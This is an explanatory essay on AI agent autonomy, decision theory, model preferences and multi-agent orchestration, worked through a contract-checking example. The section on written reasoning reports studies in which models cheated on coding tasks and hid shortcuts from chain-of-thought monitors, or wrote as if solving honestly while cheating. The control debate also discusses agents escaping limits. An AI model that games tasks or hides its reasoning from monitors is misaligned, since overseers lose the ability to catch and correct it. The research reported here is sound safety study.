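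Run time is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that divides the work among subagents, finishes the same work sooner, while a harder task takes longer. If build C checks the 40 contracts in four minutes instead of twelve because the register responds faster, its autonomy has not fallen. The length of a turn also does not show what the agent was free to decide, since a script can run for hours with no freedom to decide anything.

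Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring latitude. Its classifier identified the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about eight when users kept control of execution. Independence and latitude therefore tend to increase together, though they are distinct.

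In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In this mode a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier turn lengths, but it supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can choose a level of autonomy separately from the model's abilities.

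OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models, so an agent that can safely work alone on one job may need frequent help with another.

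### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego think the AI Act and the NIST framework are wrong to describe autonomy in levels. They object that this puts a chatbot and an agent with live tools on one spectrum, as if they differed only in how closely a person watches them. In their view, a system becomes autonomous when its structure changes to include the agent loop.

Osmond and Jego are right that less supervision does not turn one kind of system into the other. Build B is still a workflow if no employee supervises it. But they also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action, and a developer can include that step for some calls and omit it for others. If build C reads 40 contracts, searches the register 40 times and sends six letters, the company can require confirmation for all 86 calls, for only the six letters, or for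 none, without changing the loop.

Permissions vary in the same way. Osmond and Jego themselves want regulators to look at instructions, access rights and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment), and each of these can be stricter or looser. Neither "autonomous" nor "not autonomous" describes well how one of Vorwerck's interviewees uses Claude. The interviewee, a platform engineering manager at the health company Garner Health, lets Claude work in auto mode but does not let the classifier approve emails or messages to other people.

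A system's autonomy depends on its model as well as the structure of its software. Two models in the same loop with the same permissions can differ in how often they ask for help. Boddy and Joseph propose a "slider" for independent operation, which would adjust a model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to proceed on reasonable assumptions instead of asking, but they have not yet shown that it works.

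Mitchell and colleagues' scale avoids much of the objection because its levels differ in program structure rather than in amount of supervision. The levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Moving from a router to a single tool call may matter much less than giving a model control of the loop.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues use their scale to argue that nobody should develop agents at the top of it. Their premise is that each step up the scale transfers control from people to the system, which is nearly true by definition because the scale ranks systems by who controls the program.

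Their next premise is that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and case studies, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Errors can compound over several steps, and individually safe actions can combine to cause harm. Some benefits also grow, such as efficiency and help for users. The analysis gives good reasons to expect more risk but doesn't measure how much more.

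One objection is that human control reduces risk only if people use it well. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. In a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Together, a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people pay less attention as they approve more requests.

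This result is stronger evidence against step-by-step approval than against human control in general. Mitchell and colleagues want people to have reliable ways to override a system and clear limits on what it can do, neither of which requires approving every step. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

The argument singles out full autonomy on the premise that a system able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints could override human control altogether. At lower levels, developers decide which code the system can reach and can, for example, block its communication with outsiders. Without this premise, the argument would support caution at every level but give no special reason to stop short of full autonomy.

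Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level in two conflicting ways. Their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code, which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code do routinely. Under that definition, they are arguing against products that many people find useful. Elsewhere they specify code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt a coding agent that stays inside a secure sandbox. Their conclusion is much more plausible under this second definition, but then the constraints matter more than the ability to write code.

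Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy to weigh against these risks. AI agents are not known to have mental states, they argue, so the usual philosophical reasons for valuing agency do not obviously apply to them. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence or offset human error. They also argue that artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as climate change and hunger, would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

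Feng and colleagues suggest that an observer-level agent might be justified when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. Both are reasons to let an agent work without human input, but they do not require giving up all control, because the observer still has an off switch. Mitchell and colleagues could accept both cases as long as the agent cannot escape its limits or disable the switch.

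Build C's tools therefore matter at least as much as its approvals. With three narrow tools and no approvals, the build would be at the observer level but could do little beyond reading contracts, searching the register and saving drafts. A tool that runs arbitrary commands would remove that limit.

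## How an agent decides what to do next

An agent that is free to choose its actions must pick one at every turn of its loop. When build C finds an expired certificate for Northgate Packaging, it could draft a letter, look for a renewal elsewhere or move on to the next contract. Decision theorists would compare the expected results of these actions. Reinforcement learning researchers would ask which long-run policy each action belongs to, and some philosophers would ask what the agent had already committed to doing.

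### Weighing a letter against one more check

Expected utility theory gives each possible result a utility, a number for how good it is. An option is worth the average of its results' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that build C can now send letters itself. Of the suppliers whose certificate in the register has expired, 80% have really let their insurance lapse, and the rest have renewed without telling the company. A letter to an uninsured supplier is worth 100, a letter to an insured one costs 60 in apologies and lost goodwill, and sending nothing is worth 0. Sending the letter now is then worth

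0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68.

Build C could instead pay 5 to ask the insurer, whose answer is always right, and write only if the policy has lapsed:

0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75.

Checking first is better here, but not if the agent assigns a high enough probability to a lapse. With a 95% chance that the insurance has lapsed, sending now is worth 92 and checking first only 90. Checking is also less useful if the insurer's answer is unreliable. With the original 80% chance of a lapse and an answer that is right 90% of the time, checking first is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 − 5 = 65.8, which is less than sending at once.

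The theory can apply to an agent that never does this arithmetic. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. These conditions include completeness (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitivity (if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it prefers *x* to *z*).

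A language model is a doubtful source for these utilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers, so a company that asked a model to put a price on losing a supplier and on an uninsured accident might get figures that contradict each other.

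### Looking past the next step

Comparing single actions can mislead when one action lowers the cost of later ones. Suppose the first enquiry to the insurer costs 15, because build C has to work out how to use the insurer's service, and every later one costs 5. For one supplier, asking first is worth 65, which is less than the 68 from sending the letter without asking. For six suppliers with expired certificates, asking every time is better, because it is worth 65 + 5 × 75 = 440, compared with 6 × 68 = 408 for never asking.

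The theory of sequential decisions therefore evaluates whole policies. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward *r* at each step. Starting from state *s*, a policy π is worth

*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The best policy always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

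*V*\*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*\*(*s*′)] },

where *s*′ is the next state. Asking the insurer is the better policy unless γ is below about 0.3, that is, unless build C cares less than a third as much about each supplier as about the one before.

### Intentions as commitments

Both theories allow an agent to reconsider everything at every step. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that people have too little time for this and that intentions make it unnecessary. If build C intended, in Bratman's sense, to ask the insurer before writing to anyone else, it would have to find the means, such as the insurer's address. It would also stop considering options that conflict with the intention, such as writing to Northgate straight away, and it would not repeat the calculation for the sixth supplier without a good reason.

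Computer scientists turned this into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In the software that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed in the 1990s, beliefs, desires and intentions are separate data structures. The program updates its beliefs from new input, identifies its options, and discards those that clash with its current intentions. It then adopts a plan from a library written by programmers and carries out a step.

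Rao and Georgeff also described how firmly an agent might hold an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it comes to believe that success is impossible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. The right level of commitment depends on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents in a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared. Agents that finished every plan before reconsidering did better when the grid changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered after each step did better when it changed fast.

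### How a language-model agent picks an action

Build C has no built-in table of utilities and no plan library. At each position in its output, the model gives every possible token a score *z*, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Chen and colleagues count the method of drawing as part of the agent because it helps turn the model's outputs into actions.

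Suppose the next token settles whether build C asks the insurer (70%), drafts the letter (20%) or consults an employee (10%) at a temperature of 1. If it chose independently for each of six suppliers, it would ask the insurer about all six only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of the time. Halving the temperature raises the chance of asking the insurer about each supplier from 70% to 91%. An expected utility maximiser would pick the best option every time. The formula for these probabilities has the same shape as the one MacDermott and colleagues use to measure goal-directedness, but *z* scores a continuation of the text and doesn't separate how likely a lapse is from how much a mistaken letter would cost. The model can still write out a calculation that weighs the two before it acts, as a "thought" in the sense of *ReAct*.

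A written plan is also a thought of this kind. A line such as "ask the insurer before drafting" usually makes actions that fit it more likely, but the model doesn't have to follow the line and can rewrite it when a tool returns an error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2024 test in which GPT-4 planned trips under many constraints at once. Only 0.6% of its final plans met all the constraints, though it met individual ones far more often. Agents lost track of the whole task while working on a part, or forgot which constraints they had already satisfied. Stronger reasoning models met all the constraints in about 10% of plans, and the best combination of a model with outside programs that checked its plans did so in about 65%. Today's models are much better, but outside checks are useful even when the planner is strong.

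An agent can also produce several plans and choose among them. If each of five independent plans has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but an agent that can't tell good plans from bad ones still succeeds only 30% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which sampling more attempts did not reliably help, because the agents often couldn't identify the attempt that had succeeded. The agent also has to compare its options before taking any irreversible step. For example, Build C can draft five letters to Northgate, but it has to choose the best one before sending anything.

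An agent also has to decide when to stop. In the expected utility model, it should stop checking when another check would lower its expected utility. Build C's loop applies no such test, so it may end too early or too late. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in long conversations, coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated calls that had already failed. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for completion. The harness could apply such a criterion by keeping the loop running until it has a finding for each of the 40 contracts.

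| Part of the theory | Counterpart in build C | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and utilities | Estimates that the model writes down | A rule that the best option wins |
| State | The context, as a record of what the agent has observed | Facts that no tool has returned |
| Policy | The model and the method of drawing tokens | Little |
| Reward | Scores during training | Usually any reward during the run |
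| Beliefs and desires | Text in the context, and whatever training has stored in the network | A separate store that software can inspect and keep consistent |
| Intentions | A written plan | A mechanism that enforces the commitment |

The sequential model fits best, partly because developers use it to train agents. It also explains why training is difficult when a run of 90 actions receives only one score at the end, since that score gives little information about which action was at fault. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly respond by scoring individual steps.

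### Whether a model's preferences are coherent

A utility function can describe build C's choices only if the choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. A model had to say which of two outcomes it preferred, and the researchers presented the pairs in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that

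P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, matched the choices as closely as possible. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

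Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries and again found unequal values when the model had to state a preference. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

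This limits what can be predicted from the ranking, because agents at work usually have a neutral option. Build C, for example, can always leave a letter unsent or ask an employee. But it doesn't quite refute the original finding. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and "no preference" could be a trained answer of the same kind.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model's preferences follow a single ranking. If its inconsistent choices came from random noise around one ranking, a model that usually picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models violated this rule too often for noise to explain, even after the researchers controlled for wording,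 order and labels. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model ranks three suppliers by urgency as A, B, C in a third of its runs, as B, C, A in another third, and as C, A, B in the rest. It will then put A before B in two thirds of runs, B before C in two thirds, and C before A in two thirds. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. However, one small model needed nearly five rankings to account for its answers about which of two cities has more people. Because that question has a correct answer, patchy knowledge seems a likelier cause there than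 competing values.

Stating a choice also has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models made fewer cyclic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For occupational tasks, this trend was no longer clear after the researchers removed models with a strong bias towards one position in the list. Grok 3 showed such a bias in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), where it chose the first of four meaningless labels all 50 times, even though their order changed.

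Wang and colleagues also found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The gap was larger for more capable models. The experiment measured which task a model picked, not how carefully it worked on a task it had been given, so the result may not apply to an agent assigned to check 40 contracts, even though that work is tedious.

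The evidence on whether preferences carry over into work is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not write better for an outcome they ranked highly, but they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Judges preferred those texts to texts with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results described later actions much better than stated preferences did. The company would therefore do better to watch which suppliers get letters from build C than to ask the model how it weighs a mistaken letter against an uninsured supplier.

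### What written reasoning reveals

Build C's log might contain the line "The register shows no renewal, so I will draft a letter." This explains the draft only if the model would have acted differently without that finding. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect that it often would. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before acting, and a model can carry out intermediate steps of its computation in that text. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Requiring the models to give reasons first shifted their ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, so writing the reasons can change the choice as well as describe it.

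A model's written reasoning can also expose behaviour that is hard to see from outside. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, during coding tasks. This could reveal cheating far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs.

Training can destroy this advantage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly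 quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the share of shortcuts the model mentioned stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading without targeting it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly.

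Reasoning that looks honest can also be ambiguous. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research points to findings that a single sentence of reasoning only makes an action more or less likely, so a stated reason often fits several incompatible explanations. The company could test the reason stated in build C's log by rerunning contract 17 with a renewal added to the register. If the model still drafts the letter, the missing renewal was not its reason.

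### Whether predicting text can be deciding

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that build C decides anything. The model estimates how likely each token is to come next, and software samples one. On this view, a tool call is just more text, and predicting a decision-maker's words does not amount to making a decision.

The comparison with weather fails in one respect, because build C's output causes the search, while a forecast doesn't cause rain. "Prediction" also describes only part of how these models are trained. They first learn to continue text, and developers then train reasoning models with rewards for their final answers. After that, a high probability for a tool call can reflect those rewards as well as how likely a human author would have been to write it.

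On a functionalist account, a system decides if it selects one of several available actions, and if changing its information or its goal would change which action it selects. Build C therefore decides to write to Northgate if it would not have done so had it found a renewal or had the company asked only for a list. Random sampling doesn't rule this out, since the model still sets the probabilities. Build A also responds to dates, but its programmer settled every response in advance, so it decides in a much weaker sense.

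This reply works for most practical purposes, and researchers who study preferences rely on something similar. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which lets them avoid questions about consciousness. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had rankings. Neither usage would satisfy a realist about Davidson's theory of action, who requires an agent to have actual beliefs.

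Intentions are a problem even for the functionalist. An intention in Bratman's sense should persist until there is a reason to change it. But if compaction deletes the line in which build C planned to ask the insurer first, the model may write to the remaining suppliers without asking, even though it has been given no reason to change the plan. A developer can provide some of the missing stability by storing the plan outside the context and having the harness block letters to those suppliers until the model has asked the insurer.

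## What orchestration is and how it divides work among agents

A single agent only has to manage its own plan. Once the company gives its 40 contracts to several agents, someone or something must also stop them from repeating or undoing each other's work. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a developer who did this by hand until late August 2026. He ran several coding agents at once, none of which could see the others. He copied bug reports from a customer support thread into a coding thread and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

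### Coordination as managing dependencies

Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". They drew on economics, organisation theory and computer science, and wanted a definition that would fit both people and programs. If two activities don't depend on each other, there is nothing to coordinate. An agent can read contract 17 without any information about contract 18, so most of the contract check needs very little coordination. Some is still needed because a letter has to wait for a finding, two contracts with one supplier should lead to one letter, and all the workers search the same register.

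Malone and Crowston list several ways to manage each kind of dependency. If three people in a workshop need the same machine, they can use it in order of arrival, keep to time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The same methods would work for a certificate register that accepted only one query at a time. They also work for assigning tasks, since a worker's time is a limited resource too.

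One of their assumptions fits language models poorly. They expected incentives to matter less in software than among people, because a programmer usually controls a program module's incentives completely. A developer has less control over a model that may have acquired goals in training.

The table lists the main functions of coordination and one way for build D to perform each.

| Function | Why it is necessary | In build D |
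|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | The parts must add up to the whole | Four batches of ten contracts |
| Assigning the parts | Workers have limited time and abilities | One batch for each worker |
| Ordering and parallel running | Some steps need the results of others | Workers run at the same time, and letters come afterwards |
| Passing information | One agent's output must reach another in a usable form | A written brief goes out, and a list of findings comes back |
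| Combining results | Several outputs must become one | Code merges the findings by supplier number |
| Checking | An output may be wrong or incomplete | Code compares the findings with the 40 file names |
| Stopping | Agents can stop too early or continue too long | The run ends when every contract has a finding, or after two rounds |
| Recovering | A worker may fail | A new worker takes any missing contract |

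### Orchestration and choreography

Software engineers used the word "orchestration" long before language models could call tools. In *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, Peltz (2003) was writing about companies that connect their systems over the internet. In an orchestration, one party controls the process, while in a choreography each party describes its own part in the exchange and no single process manages the whole. According to Barker and colleagues in *Choreographing Web Services*, no party to a choreography truly owns the conversation. Peltz gives the example of a program that orchestrates a purchase by receiving a buyer's request, asking several suppliers for quotes in parallel and assembling a proposal.

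A choreographed version of build D would have no orchestrator. Every worker would use a shared list and follow the same rules: claim the lowest-numbered unclaimed contract, check it, record the finding, and draft a letter only if the supplier doesn't already have one. This version could survive the loss of any one worker if the rules let others take over its unfinished contracts. But no component would be responsible for the whole job. If twelve contracts turned out to be scans that no worker could read, each worker might skip them and move on.

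Writers on language-model agents use "orchestration" more broadly. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to any overall structure that governs how agents interact, whether centralised, distributed or mixed. By that usage, the choreographed build D is distributed orchestration.

Central control reduces the number of communication links. Ten agents need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links if every pair communicates, but only 9 if one agent acts as a hub and the others communicate only with it. In general, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links if every pair communicates and *n* − 1 with a hub, so for 100 agents the numbers are 4,950 and 99.

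Fewer links make a run easier to follow and leave fewer places for misunderstandings. But a message between workers then takes two steps instead of one, and every report takes up room in the hub's context. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) add that an orchestrator can become a single source of error, since its mistakes spread to every subtask it delegates. They also point out that the links don't determine who makes the final decision. Two systems can have identical links, but one may leave the final answer to a central agent while the other has the agents vote.

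### What a framework adds to a harness

A harness runs one model's loop. An orchestration framework starts several such loops, controls what each receives and when it runs, and combines the results. A protocol is a shared set of rules and message formats that agents or frameworks use to exchange tasks. Other software has to run the agents and choose among them.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a more exact account of what a developer has to specify:

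- the agents, and the form of their inputs and outputs
- who may send messages to whom
- who makes each kind of decision
- when agents act: on receiving a message, all together in rounds, or each at its own pace
- how their outputs combine
- when the run ends
- what happens when an agent fails.

This specification refers to agents only by their inputs and outputs, so the company could replace the model inside build D's workers without changing the specification. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, developers can implement it in existing frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI.

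Coordinating agents can take very little extra software. *Orchestral AI* (2026) outlines a design in which a manager calls each worker as an ordinary tool, and a worker cannot distinguish a person's request from another agent's. With this design, build D would need little more than a harness and a tool that starts another copy of it. This may be why product names blur the distinction between harnesses and orchestration software. For example, Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls a group of coordinated agents a "multi-agent harness".

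### Splitting the task

A good split leaves few dependencies between the parts. If build D divides the work by contract, it sends out four briefs and gets back four reports. If it divides the work by function, with one worker reading contracts, another searching the register and a third writing letters, the supplier numbers from all 40 contracts have to pass from the first worker to the second. A functional split is more attractive when the steps need different tools or permissions, for instance if the company wants only one worker to access the register.

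Dividing the contracts by supplier would prevent duplicate letters, because both of Northgate's contracts would go to the same worker. But the orchestrator would first have to identify each contract's supplier, which may require opening all 40 files.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to the workers in Claude Code, recommends delegating work that is self-contained and can return a summary. It advises keeping work in one conversation when the phases share a lot of context or the user needs frequent discussion. Checking a batch of contracts is well suited to delegation, but settling the wording of a sensitive letter with an employee is not. Groth gives each of his agents an "outcome", such as a bug fix or a new feature, which he can accept or reject separately from the others.

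A developer can also fix the split in code beforehand, or let a model propose one at the start and revise it as results arrive. If the contracts turn out to refer to 30 amendments in another folder, no worker in a fixed split will be assigned to read them.

### Assigning the parts

The simplest way to assign work is for a developer to specify which agent gets each task. Claude Code leaves more of the choice to the model. Each subagent has a description of its purpose, and Claude delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches its description. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* calls this kind of choice "routing" and treats it as one mechanism within orchestration.

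Much earlier, Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a system in which the workers helped determine how tasks were assigned. It was a network of processors with no shared memory or central control, and no processor had enough information to solve the whole problem. A processor with a task to assign was the manager for that task, and the processor that carried it out was the contractor.

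1. The manager announces the task. The announcement contains a short description, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must include and a deadline.
2. Processors that meet the requirements rank the announcements they have received. When one becomes free, it bids on the task that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids. It awards the contract at once if a bid is good enough, and otherwise waits for more.
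4. The contractor does the work, or splits it and announces the parts, which makes it a manager as well.

Smith simulated a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. In his example, processor 25 announces a task that requires a sensor in its area and requests each bidder's position and equipment. Processor 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and processor 25 awards it a contract to supply data from two of them. The protocol lets each side choose by its own criteria, so managers can select sensors of different types spread across their areas, while sensor processors can select the nearest manager.

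Bidding wouldn't help build D if its four workers were identical. It would be more useful if only some workers could read scans and the orchestrator didn't know which of them were free. Even then, the bids might be unreliable, because a language model may misjudge how well it reads scans, whereas Smith's processors bid with plain facts, such as a position. The descriptions in Claude Code are a little like permanent bids, except that they don't show whether a worker is busy.

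An orchestrator may also have to choose which model runs a worker. Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, have a coordinating agent choose the worker's role, such as analyst or coder, while a separate algorithm chooses the model for that step. The algorithm estimates how far the task has progressed, *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much further each model would take it, *ŷ*. The value of using a model is then

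*V*(1 − *g*)*ŷ*,

where *V* sets how much quality matters relative to cost. The algorithm subtracts penalties for time and money, which grow as the task uses up its budget, and picks the model with the highest score. Suppose that an expensive model would add 0.3 to progress and a cheap one 0.2. The expensive model's advantage is 0.08*V* when *g* is 0.2, but only 0.01*V* when *g* is 0.9. A price difference worth paying early in the run may therefore not be worth paying near the end.

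### Ordering, combining and stopping

A step can start once it has everything it needs, and steps that don't need each other's results can run at the same time. A run takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many workers there are. Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default so that Claude can keep working, but it waits for a subagent when Claude needs the result to continue.

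How to combine results depends on why there are several. If each worker had different contracts, code can simply join the lists. If three workers read the same contract, something has to settle their disagreements. Suppose each gets a date right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

However, three copies of one model are unlikely to err independently. If they all misread the same badly worded clause, the vote makes the mistake look more certain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also warn that choosing a single answer can amplify an error by selecting an outlier, whereas averaging can cancel independent errors.

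A run can stop when the job is complete, when the agents agree closely enough, or when it reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. Only the first condition tests for success, and it requires a criterion that the software can check.

Limits on individual agents may not be enough to limit a group of them. Claude Code lets a subagent start subagents of its own, down to five levels below the main conversation. If every agent allowed to start subagents started four, there would be 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 subagents. A developer who wants to control spending also needs a limit on the whole run.

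### Fixed sequences and parallel workers

In a fixed sequence, code runs one agent after another, and each works from what came before. Each stage can be a full agent with its own loop, unlike the steps in build B. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) gives the example of a researcher, a writer and an editor. Unless the developer adds a route or a pause for it, the writer can't go back to the researcher for another source, and the editor can't ask the user whether to use British or American English.

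Errors made early in a sequence tend to persist. If three stages each handle a contract correctly 95% of the time, and no later stage catches earlier mistakes, only 0.95³, or about 86%, of contracts come out right. But the order is predictable, so a sequence is a sensible choice when the steps never change.

With parallel workers, code starts several agents at once and collects their outputs. The agents can work on different parts of the job, or answer the same question so that their answers can be compared. Build D would follow this pattern if a developer's code always gave ten contracts to each of four workers. If a model decides how to divide the contracts, the pattern is an orchestrator with workers.

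### Build D from start to finish

The following version of build D divides the orchestrator's job between code and a model. The model writes the briefs and letters, while the code controls when workers run, merges their findings and ends the run.

```
files = the 40 contracts
findings = empty list
round = 0

while some file has no finding and round < 2:
    round = round + 1
    remaining = files without a finding
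    briefs = model("Divide these contracts among up to four
                    workers and write a brief for each", remaining)
    in parallel, for each brief:
        report = agent_loop(brief,
                            tools = [read file, search register],
                            turn limit = 30)
        add report to findings

expired = findings marked "expired", grouped by supplier number
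for each supplier in expired:
    letter = model("Draft one letter to this supplier", its findings)
    save letter as a draft
list any file that still has no finding, for an employee
```

In the first round, the model receives 40 file names and writes four briefs. In the second brief, it asks the worker to check contracts 11 to 20 and return each contract's file name, supplier number, expiry date and status. The model also has to tell the worker that the register requires a supplier number, because the worker starts with a fresh context and would otherwise have to find out from an error message.

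With one tool call per turn, a worker needs ten turns to read its contracts, ten to search the register and one to report, or 21 in all. The third worker overlooks contract 23 and reports after 19 turns. Nothing in its loop detects the omission, but the code counts only 39 findings for 40 files and starts a second round, in which the model writes one brief for one new worker. That worker takes three turns to read contract 23, search the register and report that the insurance is valid.

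Six contracts now have the status "expired". Contracts 17 and 34, which different workers checked, share the supplier number S-0417. The code groups them, so the model drafts five letters and Northgate Packaging gets only one.

The whole run takes 92 calls to a model: two to write briefs, 82 in the first round of workers, three in the second, and five for the letters. Many of these happen at the same time. The longest chain is

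1 + 21 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 31.

Build C would need 86 consecutive turns for 40 contracts, 40 searches, five letters and a closing message. If every turn took the same time, build D would finish in a little over a third of build C's time despite making more calls. A slow worker could reduce this advantage, because the code waits for every report before it starts the next round.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes such a run as a graph of events, including the orchestrator's decisions, calls to workers, messages and the merging of results. The agents' choices determine which events the graph contains. Here, the worker for contract 23 exists only because another worker overlooked that file, so a second run of the same code could produce a different graph.

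### Giving the orchestrator a loop of its own

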